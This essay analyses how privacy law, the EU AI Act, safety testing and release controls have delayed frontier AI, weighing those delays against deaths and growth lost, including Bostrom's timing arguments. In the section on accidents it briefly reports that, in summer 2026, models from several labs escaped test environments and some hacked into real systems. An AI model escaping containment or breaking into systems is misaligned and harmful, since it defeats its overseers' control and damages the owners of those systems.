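Factual recall suffers most, probably because the training procedure treats a fact that appears in only a few documents much like a private detail. A model that lacks a fact may also invent one. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) is about this problem.

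Google's team estimates that private training today produces models about as good as ordinary training did five years ago. If a law imposed the same loss on frontier models, it would delay capabilities by years, whereas even doubling the compute needed would delay them by three to five months at recent rates of growth. The estimate for the privacy delay is a crude extrapolation from one small model, and the gap should narrow as developers learn to train this way. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, worked out how to divide a compute budget between model size, batch size and training steps for a given level of privacy, and the VaultGemma team built on their method.

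The team also tested the benefit by giving VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million excerpts from its training data and checking whether it produced the next 50. They detected no memorised text. Every ordinary Gemma model had memorised some, though newer ones had memorised less than older ones because of other changes in training. Less demanding measures can therefore provide part of the protection, but without a guarantee. VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens at a time, so a phone number that appears on hundreds of web pages gets much less protection.

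Google has since used differential privacy to fine-tune models with several billion parameters, according to *JAX-Privacy* (2026). Fine-tuning is additional training on a smaller dataset, and making only this stage private doesn't protect anything the model memorised in pretraining. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that regulators overestimate such leaks, and that meaningful differential privacy can take more than ten points off a model's accuracy for no good reason. VaultGemma's scores are consistent with a large loss of accuracy, but whether the loss is justified depends on whose data it is. A hospital that trains a model on patient records has more reason to accept it than a company training on public web pages.

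### What the GDPR did to innovation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018 to companies that process the personal data of people in the EU, wherever the companies are based. They need a legal basis, such as consent, and have to state their purpose in advance. Companies that break the rules risk a fine of up to 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger.

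*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reports the most dramatic result. In data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store, over a third of apps left when the GDPR took effect, and the rate at which new ones entered fell by 47.2%. Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, object that Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps in the same months. Apple's store, which is subject to the same law, had no similar drop, and Europe accounted for less than 18% of Play Store revenue. These are strong reasons to doubt the size of the estimate, but the law probably did cause some apps to be withdrawn. In a survey of 650 German developers by Janßen and colleagues, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs.

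Most other studies use difference in differences. They measure how much European companies changed after the GDPR and subtract the change among companies elsewhere. *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world* (Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau, 2025) applies this method to AI patents filed in the United States from 48 countries between 2000 and 2019. It estimates that the law reduced AI patents in the affected countries by 10.8% a year.

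Yoon and colleagues start their "after" period in 2011, which they treat as the year the GDPR was announced. That is seven years before the law applied and just before deep learning took off, largely in American companies. If the boom favoured America for other reasons, the difference would wrongly appear as an effect of the GDPR. They still found an effect when they started the period in 2016 or 2018, but the boom was continuing then too.

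*Innovation and the GDPR*, a February 2026 review by Martin and von Grafenstein, makes the same objection to a study of cloud computing. It also cites a patent study by Frey and Presidente with a much smaller result: European companies' AI patents fell by 1.1% after 2018. These companies also moved slightly towards AI that needs less data.

The evidence on venture funding is more worrying for Europe. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* compares data-heavy industries with other industries, in both Europe and the United States, before and after the GDPR. This removes the influence of anything that affected all European industries equally. Funding rounds with American investors and no EU participant fell by 19.2% in data-heavy European industries, relative to the others. A boom in American AI could still explain part of the drop, since AI is a data-heavy industry.

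Martin and von Grafenstein expected to find that the GDPR had done little harm to innovation, but concluded that it had done quite a lot. The measured effects are mostly small, but they come mainly from the law's first three years. More recent survey results are worse. In 2024, 52% of German companies told the industry association BitKom that the GDPR obstructed their use of AI, up from 34% two years before. The economic institute ZEW, using different questions, got 24%, up from 13% in 2020. Companies risk nothing by complaining in a survey, and both numbers may partly reflect that more companies were trying to use AI. However, a study of 11 large American financial companies found that those with more European business invested more in AI, perhaps because the GDPR had forced them to put their data in order.

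Lost innovation in Europe would delay AGI only if some of it would have reached the frontier, and most frontier companies are American. A weaker European industry probably means fewer competitors and fewer useful products built on frontier models.

### Late launches

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* gives the best figures on how these rules affect frontier companies. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and the figure for the UK was 7%. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases across both markets mainly to regulation, especially data protection law. Models that handle images, sound or video were affected more than text models. In the first five months of 2026, no public release came late to either market.

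These are release delays, and individual cases show how little they touched research:

- Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI restored it there about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before the block and kept working on its models throughout.
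- Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, reached the EU as a web app 71 days late, while it was the highest-ranked model in the world. European developers could build on it through Anthropic's programming interface from the first day.
- In June 2024 Meta paused a plan to train its models on European users' public posts. Its AI assistant reached the EU in March 2025, about a year and a half after its American debut.

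Meta's case is the only one of the three in which the rules affected how models were trained as well as their release. Even so, Meta released Llama 3.1, its largest model up to then, in July 2024, a month into the pause. European posts may have made its later models better at European languages and culture, but nothing suggests that the lack of them delayed Meta's research.

The UK has broadly the same data protection law as the EU, but Arnal points out in *AI at Risk in the EU* that it cleared Meta's training much sooner. Arnal blames the way EU countries apply the law, often with contradictory interpretations. If the EU had matched the UK's record in the GovAI data, more than a third of its late or missing releases would have arrived on time. That assumes the companies delayed for legal reasons, but according to the think tank CEPA, many European policymakers suspect that American companies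 hold products back to make a political point.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems by how risky their use is, and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The EU has postponed the first set of rules but not the second. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, the dates are now:

| Rules | Apply from |
| --- | --- |
| Bans on certain practices | 2 February 2025 |
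| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

The EU postponed the high-risk rules mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. Companies that follow an official standard are presumed to comply with the law, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared in October 2026. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the amendment that moved the dates took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules would have applied. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real, because the EU delayed the rules without removing demands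 that Raposo considers excessive.

Because the high-risk rules were postponed, people will wait 12 to 16 months longer for much of the Act's protection against bias. Frontier developers gained little from the postponement because they already have to document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. They have further safety duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which the Act presumes to pose systemic risks. GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed any release, but its data cover only ten months of the rules for general-purpose models and none of the period in which the EU can enforce them.

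### Are these delays worth it?

Since these rules barely slow the frontier, they have to be worth it for the ordinary harms they prevent.

Some of those harms have been severe. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because it used a risk model that counted foreign nationality against them. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Leaks have so far done less damage. Shortly before Italy blocked ChatGPT, a bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed payment details of about 1% of paying subscribers.

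As a rough calculation, suppose a million people get a product 71 days late, and each would have valued it at 50 cents a day. The delay costs them €35.5 million. That loss is offset if the delay spares 35,500 people a leak that each would have paid €1,000 to avoid. Nobody has good estimates of these quantities, and a delay prevents harm only if the company uses it to fix something. OpenAI did change ChatGPT during the Italian block. It is less clear what Europeans gained from waiting 71 days for the Claude web app, since businesses could already offer them the same model.

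Fairness adjustments like those Rodolfa and colleagues tested are clearly worth making, since they have almost no downside and help reach people whom the model would have missed. Privacy rules seem most burdensome in medical research. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, a working paper by Kang and Kao found that the pharmaceutical companies most exposed to the GDPR ran about 18% fewer mid-stage drug trials after it took effect. One Scandinavian research group wrote that it had spent more time complying with the GDPR than on research. If that delayed even one effective treatment by a year or two, the loss to patients could easily exceed the harm from many data leaks.

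Some defenders of these rules reject this kind of accounting. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, says in TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts, But Civil Societies Say Safety Comes* that data protection is a fundamental right and that developers should take it into account when they design AI tools. On this view, other people's enjoyment of a product doesn't justify using someone's data unlawfully, just as it wouldn't justify using stolen goods. The argument doesn't depend on AI posing any risk of catastrophe. But where the UK protects the same right with a shorter delay, the extra delay in the EU needs some other defence.

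Critics of the rules have a better argument in who bears the burden. Large companies have lawyers, money and their own stores of customer data. A new company often has to get its data from others, which is what the GDPR makes hardest. In the German data that Martin and von Grafenstein review, smaller and younger companies account for the shift away from radically new products. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024), a study of 6,387 websites, found that visits had fallen by 10% after 18 months, with the losses concentrated among the smallest sites. (Some of that fall may be visitors who refused tracking and so disappeared from the statistics.)

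The AI Act's extra duties for the largest models fall on large companies, because small ones don't train such models. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* reports that the 2026 amendment also simplifies obligations for smaller organisations. Privacy law has no comparable threshold, and the companies building AGI are among those best able to absorb its costs.

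## How much delay have tests, safeguards and release controls caused so far?

Safety tests and release controls apply directly to the most capable models, so they are more likely than privacy law to delay AGI. So far they have mostly delayed releases, by between a few days and nine months. The clearest case of a company delaying a frontier model's training for safety is Anthropic's in November 2026, which probably set back AI capabilities by only a few days.

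| Date | Constraint | Length | What it held up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February–November 2019 | OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 | 9 months | Release of the largest version |
| August 2022–March 2023 | Testing and safety training of GPT-4 | 7 months | Release |
| Spring 2025 | OpenAI's shortened tests | Days, for some testers | Release |
| July–August 2025 | Extra tests of OpenAI's open-weight model | About 3 weeks | Release |
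| From April 2026 | Anthropic's restrictions on its Mythos models | Open-ended | General release |
| From June 2026 | US government access before release | Up to 30 days, voluntary | Release |
| 12 June–1 July 2026 | US export controls on two Anthropic models | 19 days | Use of existing models |
| 2026 | US request to limit GPT-5.6 | Temporary | Wider release |
| Autumn 2026 | Anthropic's work on its misuse filters | Open-ended | General release |
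| Autumn 2026 | Anthropic's extra testing and monitoring of one model | Open-ended | Full internal use |
| November 2026–January 2027 | Anthropic's higher standard of alignment and security | At least 6 weeks | Pretraining |
| From November 2026 | Anthropic's waiting period | 14 days per model | Use in capabilities research |

### Testing before release, 2019–2025

In February 2019 OpenAI published a small version of GPT-2 but withheld the largest because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake text. It released the largest version that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

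GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and came out on 14 March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes safety research, risk assessment and repeated rounds of improvement in between, with more than 50 outside experts trying to make the model misbehave. Only part of those seven months should count as delay caused by safety work, because training on human feedback also makes a model more useful, as it had with InstructGPT, and OpenAI needed some of the time to prepare a product anyway.

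OpenAI also asked forecasters how the launch might speed up the race between AI companies. The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the acceleration, but OpenAI did not wait. Their reasoning affects how to read the table, because holding a model back can slow other companies even while its developer's own research continues. A release shows rivals what is possible and attracts investment.

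By 2025 OpenAI was testing much faster. The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that staff and outside testers had only days to examine its latest models, whereas some testers had six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient, which is plausible for tests with a fixed set of questions. But someone who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. A tester with a week would have missed them, so some of the time saved probably came from less thorough testing.

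In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company needed to run more safety tests because it couldn't take the weights back after release. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August, about three weeks late. It had also postponed the model in June, but Altman attributed that earlier delay to an unexpected research advance. Before the release, OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and found that even this copy fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. The July delay can't have held back the most capable AI, because gpt-oss was weaker than models OpenAI was already selling.

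### The release controls of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to selected companies and maintainers of important software, so they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic has also restricted later Mythos models, while offering its Fable models to the public.

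A restricted release makes almost everyone wait for the model, with no set end date. It needn't slow Anthropic's own research, and Patel warns that it may even speed that research up by sparing staff the work of a full launch.

That June, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before their release. A company that grants access while it is still building filters and user interfaces may not have to delay its launch, but one that leaves that work until the government has finished could lose the full 30 days.

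The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They were available again on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. That seems right, since a company that has seen the government force a rival to withdraw two models has good reason to treat a request as mandatory. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework in early November, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell how many launches it has delayed.

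### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

The measures Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 affect training and internal use as well as release. They came nine months after Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally.

Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), published in The Straits Times. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. Amodei says no incident prompted the decision.

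The six-week delay applies to the pretraining of Anthropic's next model. Some coverage, including CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), confused it with a separate measure and presented it as a delay to the release of the latest model. Anthropic has separately paused the general release of new frontier models, with no end date, because its misuse classifiers (the filters that detect harmful requests) weren't good enough for more capable models. It also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

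The staffing changes may slow Anthropic's research more than the six-week delay does. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company has indefinitely moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Most come from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, are following them. Pretraining can start in January, but these people will still be in their new roles. Lifland's estimate that dangerous capabilities will be delayed by two to three days covers only the postponed pretraining.

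Anthropic has used part of the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the company's own models found many of them, and that the company now keeps its most sensitive models on restricted computing clusters. We can't tell from the count how many of the issues a thief could have used to steal a model.

The six-week pause may not have caused a real delay. A commenter on LessWrong, under StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), wonders whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training in any case. The question is reasonable because Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. If the next run could not have started before mid-December, most of the six weeks would have passed anyway, as in the earlier example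 where new chips arrived late. Another commenter replies that a fake pause would probably produce a whistleblower. Outsiders could also notice, since CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluator, and two other organisations roughly the access an employee has.

Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading earlier that month and had fallen below their initial price the week before, rose by about 8% on the morning of the announcement. A single morning is weak evidence, especially as Nolan mentions that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in breaking encryption had spread over the weekend. Still, the rise doesn't support the idea that a company can't afford to announce a delay.

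### What a 14-day wait adds up to

Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research, but allows its use for safety and security work immediately. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment and a first small step, and would like a law to require 60 to 90 days.

The wording may leave a gap. Read literally, it starts the wait after training, so it doesn't cover snapshots of an unfinished model, like those of Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's staff were using.

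Research doesn't stop during the wait, because staff can go on using the previous model. The company loses only the extra speed that the new model would have given it. If research goes x times as fast with the new model as with the old one, the work done in w days of waiting would have taken w/x days with the new model. The wait therefore costs

w(1 − 1/x) days

If every new model brings the same speed-up, the delays from a 14-day wait are:

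| Research speed with the new model | Delay per model | Delay over six models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 times the old speed | 2.3 days | 14 days |
| 1.5 times | 4.7 days | 28 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 42 days |
| No progress at all without the new model | 14 days | 84 days |

The bottom row is Häggström's figure, the upper limit for six models. A company gets close to it only if each model makes the one before it nearly useless for research.

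Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They say the delay is modest because the best model already in use is only slightly behind the new one. The 37-day estimate fits well with Lifland's estimates of two to four weeks for earlier milestones, since the delay grows as more generations of models pass. But all these figures come from modelling by the AI Futures Project, Lifland's forecasting group, so their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right.

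Even a 60-day wait would gain only about four months. Gould and Bostock point out that this is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

All these estimates also assume that the new model would otherwise have gone straight into research. If testing keeps it out for three weeks anyway, a simultaneous 14-day wait adds no further delay. That could easily happen at Anthropic, which has just held back one model from full internal use for further tests.

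### Did the frontier slow?

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On 9 November Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Five points is about four months' progress at the earlier rate, and *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 put the new score ahead of the trend. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within about a week.

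Frontier AI progress seems to have sped up in 2026, even though companies and the US government restricted several releases that year.

Pretraining figures suggest the same. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has published a graph of pretraining loss, which measures how badly models predict the next token. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, see remarkable acceleration in the graph over the past year or so. Researchers often convert this loss to "perplexity". A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing between eight equally likely ones. Perplexity is hard to compare across companies and leaves out everything a model gains from later training. But it measures what a company has built, regardless of any limits on who may use the finished model.

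The constraints could still have slowed progress, partly because the delays are too small to detect. At 14 points a year, six weeks correspond to 1.6 points, the 19-day withdrawal to 0.7 points and a 14-day wait to at most 0.5. Records arrive in irregular jumps that can be several points high, so a delay of one or two points would not be noticeable.

The record also belongs to whichever company is ahead. If Anthropic had never released Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra would have set about the same record at most eight days later. A constraint can therefore set one company back a great deal and barely affect the index.

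The delay is hard to measure mainly because nobody knows how fast the frontier would have moved without the constraints. The Straits Times mentions a finding by METR that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If such help would have raised the pace from 14 index points a year to 28, but constraints cut that pace by a quarter, the index would rise by 21 points a year. Progress would look faster than ever, but after a year the frontier would be seven points, or three months, behind where it could have been.

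Companies tested their models before release throughout the period since September 2024. If testing delayed every model equally, say by a month, the delay wouldn't show up in the trend, just as a fixed alignment tax doesn't change the rate of progress.

Anthropic's November measures are also too recent to have affected the index. A model that starts pretraining in January must finish it, go through further training and pass its tests before anyone outside the company can score it. If the six weeks affect the index, the effect will appear later in 2027, and it would be hard to separate from the effect of moving more than 100 people to other work.

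### Delays that follow accidents

A company can also lose time by taking too few precautions. Driverless cars are the clearest example, because they need permits that a regulator can take away.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the company had not shown it the footage of the dragging. Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country. Its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 it resumed testing with human safety drivers, but that December General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more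 than $10 billion.

The accident was one reason for that decision, but General Motors also cited competition and the cost of expanding. The way Cruise dealt with the regulator made things much worse. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials.

Waymo's suspension in November 2026 was much milder. California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says that nobody was hurt. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo's own analysis of over 270 million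 driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. That record didn't prevent the suspension, but it may help to explain why Waymo was barred only from freeways while Cruise lost its permits.

These cases are only partly comparable to AI models. A driverless car company needs public roads to earn money and to test its cars in traffic, so a suspension interrupts its research as well as its sales. An AI company can keep training models in its own data centres after a regulator takes its product off the market. The closest parallel so far is the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026, which lasted 19 days. Five months later, Anthropic held the record on Epoch AI's index.

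Cruise's accident also did not stop driverless cars in general. Waymo kept operating and expanding. If an accident forced one AI company to stop, it would delay AGI only by that company's lead over the others, unless it resulted in rules for all of them.

AI companies have already had accidents of their own. CyberScoop reports that over the summer of 2026 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others escaped from test environments, and some hacked into real systems. California sued OpenAI in November over one such break-in, alleging inadequate safeguards. By then OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which was setting benchmark records in September. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post says that safety problems that autumn had slowed OpenAI by about six weeks, but gives no source. If that is right, OpenAI lost about as much time by neglecting safety as Anthropic did through its six-week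 precaution, and OpenAI also had the break-in.

A simple calculation shows when a precaution saves time overall. Suppose that it takes t days, and that it lowers the probability of an accident by Δp. If the accident would cause a delay of D days, the precaution saves time on average when

Δp × D > t

Cruise went nearly 14 months without driverless service before General Motors gave up on it. A six-week precaution against a stoppage that long saves time on average if it makes the accident more than about ten percentage points less likely. If the accident would lead only to a 19-day withdrawal, the precaution takes longer than the withdrawal itself, so even if it is certain to work, it has to be justified by the harm it prevents.

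The result changes again if an accident is bad enough for governments to stop the training of frontier models. If the halt lasted five years, six weeks of precaution would save time on average if they lowered the chance of such an accident by a little over two percentage points. So even someone who only wants AGI as soon as possible could have reason to accept some delay.

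## What is lost while general AI is delayed?

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease or ageing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that an aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, so delaying it would mean more deaths even if nothing goes wrong. Some opponents of AGI compare building it to Russian roulette, while Bostrom compares it to risky surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but may also die waiting for a better surgeon.

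About 62 million people die each year, or 170,000 a day. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week pause delayed dangerous capabilities by two to three days. If it delayed AGI by the same amount, and AGI would have ended death as soon as it arrived, the pause would lead to 340,000 to 510,000 more deaths. The true number is probably much lower.

### How many deaths a delay would cause

A cure designed by AI wouldn't save lives immediately, because trials of a new medicine usually take years, and companies then have to manufacture it and get it to patients. For this reason, Bostrom doubts that systems just short of AGI would lower death rates quickly. AGI might shorten some of these steps, but it is unlikely to remove them all.

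This lag affects who dies because of a delay more than how many. Suppose AGI's treatments prevent no deaths in the first five years, 20% of deaths in the next five, and 50% from then on. If AGI and these benefits arrive a year late, the delay causes no extra deaths in the first five years, but about 12 million in year 6 and about 19 million in year 11. The total is 31 million, the same as the delay would cause if AGI prevented half of all deaths from its first day.

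A delay causes fewer deaths if something other than AI is the bottleneck. If the factories for a new medicine won't be ready until year 8, finishing the trials in year 6 instead of year 7 won't get it to patients sooner. Privacy law can also reduce the number of drug trials, as the GDPR seems to have done, and that delays medicines however good the AI that designed them.

The loss from delay also depends on what medicine achieves without AGI. Amodei writes of surviving an early-stage cancer that would not have been treatable fifty years ago. A treatment for ageing would matter much more. In one of Bostrom's examples, people become confident that age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for AGI would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting a little under ten years does now. Bostrom finds such a breakthrough more plausible if AGI is several decades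 away, but doesn't estimate how likely it is. This is a gap in the argument, because such a breakthrough could change the answer so much.

The loss also depends on how many years of life each prevented death adds. Bostrom usually assumes that rejuvenation would keep everyone's yearly risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years, compared with the roughly 40 years the average person has left now. If AI cured many diseases but didn't slow ageing, someone it saved from cancer at 80 would soon be at risk from something else. Bostrom also considers a gain of only 20 years, which makes the loss to each person who misses out 68 times smaller.

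### Growth and science

So far AI has raised American GDP mainly by increasing demand, through spending on data centres and a boom in share prices, rather than by making work more productive. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to simulate the economy without the data-centre boom. Construction and equipment had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, an estimate that is low mainly because Furman assumed three quarters of the investment went on imports. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, the gain was about 0.6%, or roughly $200 billion a year. Furman left productivity out of the simulation, calling the signs of an improvement "debatable and not large".

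The same model gives a rough estimate of the effects of a sudden halt. If the data-centre boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after, which would hurt but wouldn't be a recession.

Economists disagree about whether AI has begun to raise productivity. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view that companies are starting to profit from years of adapting to AI. Federal Reserve researchers Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, they say they think the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes older than generative AI, and they find that most companies use AI lightly or not at all. Use of existing models could therefore grow a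 lot during a delay. People would get the benefits of that growth with or without a delay, so the loss is whatever AGI would have added to them.

Estimates of how much AGI would add to economic growth differ enormously. ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) expects modest effects from AI over the next decade. American output per hour grew by 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007, and has grown by 1.6% a year since. If AGI restored the old rate, postponing it by a year would leave output about 0.7% lower at every later date, or roughly $230 billion a year in today's economy. Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that a fully automated economy could double its output about every year. For as long as that doubling lasted, a year's delay would leave output at half of what it would otherwise have been.

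Even in Binder's scenario, people still reach each level of wealth, just a year later. The extra year at the old standard of living is a minor inconvenience for a comfortable family but a disaster for one that can't afford enough food.

Delaying general AI may also delay scientific progress. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom expected superintelligence to bring explosive progress in every field. Most discoveries keep their value if they come later, except for the people who die before they can use them.

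### Dangers that AI might reduce

An aligned superintelligence could also help countries avoid war and defend themselves against new bioweapons. Bostrom expects such dangers to grow as other technologies improve. Suppose these dangers have a 0.1% chance each year of destroying humanity, and AGI would remove them. A two-year delay would then add about 0.2 percentage points to the risk of extinction, which has to be subtracted from any reduction in risk the delay brings by making AI safer.

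However, AI may cause some of these dangers itself. Bostrom mentions that systems just short of AGI could spread the ability to make bioweapons or run vast swarms of drones. A delay before those systems exist postpones both the danger and the remedy, but a delay after that leaves people exposed to the danger without the remedy.

A delay might also never end. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on investors' momentum, so a pause would probably turn into an "AI winter" after which progress would be hard to restart. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Anthropic's shares rose after it announced its pause, which is slight evidence against the predicted AI winter, but a six-week pause by one company is weak evidence about the effects of a general halt.

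### People now alive and people who might live later

How much these losses matter depends on whose interests count. On the person-affecting view, only people who exist count, while on the impersonal view, so does everyone who might live later, including people who will never be born if humanity dies out.

Suppose a two-year delay lowers the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, and AGI would eventually prevent half of all deaths. Among people now alive, the delay saves about 80 million lives on average (1% of 8 billion), but about 62 million people die whom AGI would have saved (half the deaths in two years). Small changes in the assumptions could reverse which number is larger. If future generations count equally, the delay is clearly worth it.

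The person-affecting view can justify taking very large risks. In Bostrom's simplest model, building superintelligence immediately is better than never building it as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. A 3% chance of living another 1,400 years gives an average of 42 more years of life, slightly more than the 40 years people have left now.

Bostrom notes that the model's risk figure can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. So the model would equally justify killing 97% of people today to let the other 3% live for 1,400 years, which almost nobody would accept. The main fault is adding up life-years as though it didn't matter who gets them, and a person-affecting view doesn't require that.

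A different problem does challenge the central claim of the view. If everyone became infertile, but all the people now alive went on to have long and happy lives, humanity would end without anyone's life being shorter or, let's suppose, less happy. Most people would still think something terrible had happened.

In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says that a full judgment would need to consider factors beyond the person-affecting analysis. Häggström replies in *Full speed ahead!* that this disclaimer lets Bostrom publish a case for speed without taking responsibility for it. He also objects that the analysis leaves out living people's own concern for future generations.

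### Astronomical waste

More than twenty years earlier, Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, had worked out what delay costs if possible future people count fully. The argument begins with how many people could exist:

1. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains ours, has about 10¹³ stars.
2. An advanced civilisation could support about 10¹⁰ people around an average star, or 10²³ people altogether.
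3. If each of them lives for about a century, every century of delay in settling these stars loses 10²³ lives. That is more than ten trillion lives a second.
4. If minds can run on computers, the loss is much larger. Each star could power about 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷. This gives 10³⁸ lives a century, or about 10²⁹ a second.

If these lives would be worth living, speeding up technology by a single second seems to do more good than almost any charity could. But a delay loses only the first part of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. Let p be the probability that humanity survives to settle the stars, T the number of years the stars remain usable, and d the delay. With the same number of people alive at any time, the expected number of future lives is proportional to

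p × (T − d)

Galaxies last for billions of years. If T is one billion years, raising p by one percentage point is worth a delay of at least 0.01 × T, or 10 million years. If p started at 50%, the same increase would be worth a delay of almost 20 million years. Bostrom therefore concludes that a utilitarian should try to make technological development as safe as possible rather than as fast as possible.

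Bostrom coined the phrase "astronomical waste" for the loss from delay, but many people now use it for the loss from extinction, as the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste* points out.

The formula does not depend on the number of stars. If humanity never leaves Earth and lasts another million years, one percentage point is still worth 10,000 years of delay. Caring less about the distant future weakens the conclusion far more than doubts about space travel do. If the value of future lives falls by 3% a year, one percentage point is worth only about four months of delay.

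### Objections to counting possible people

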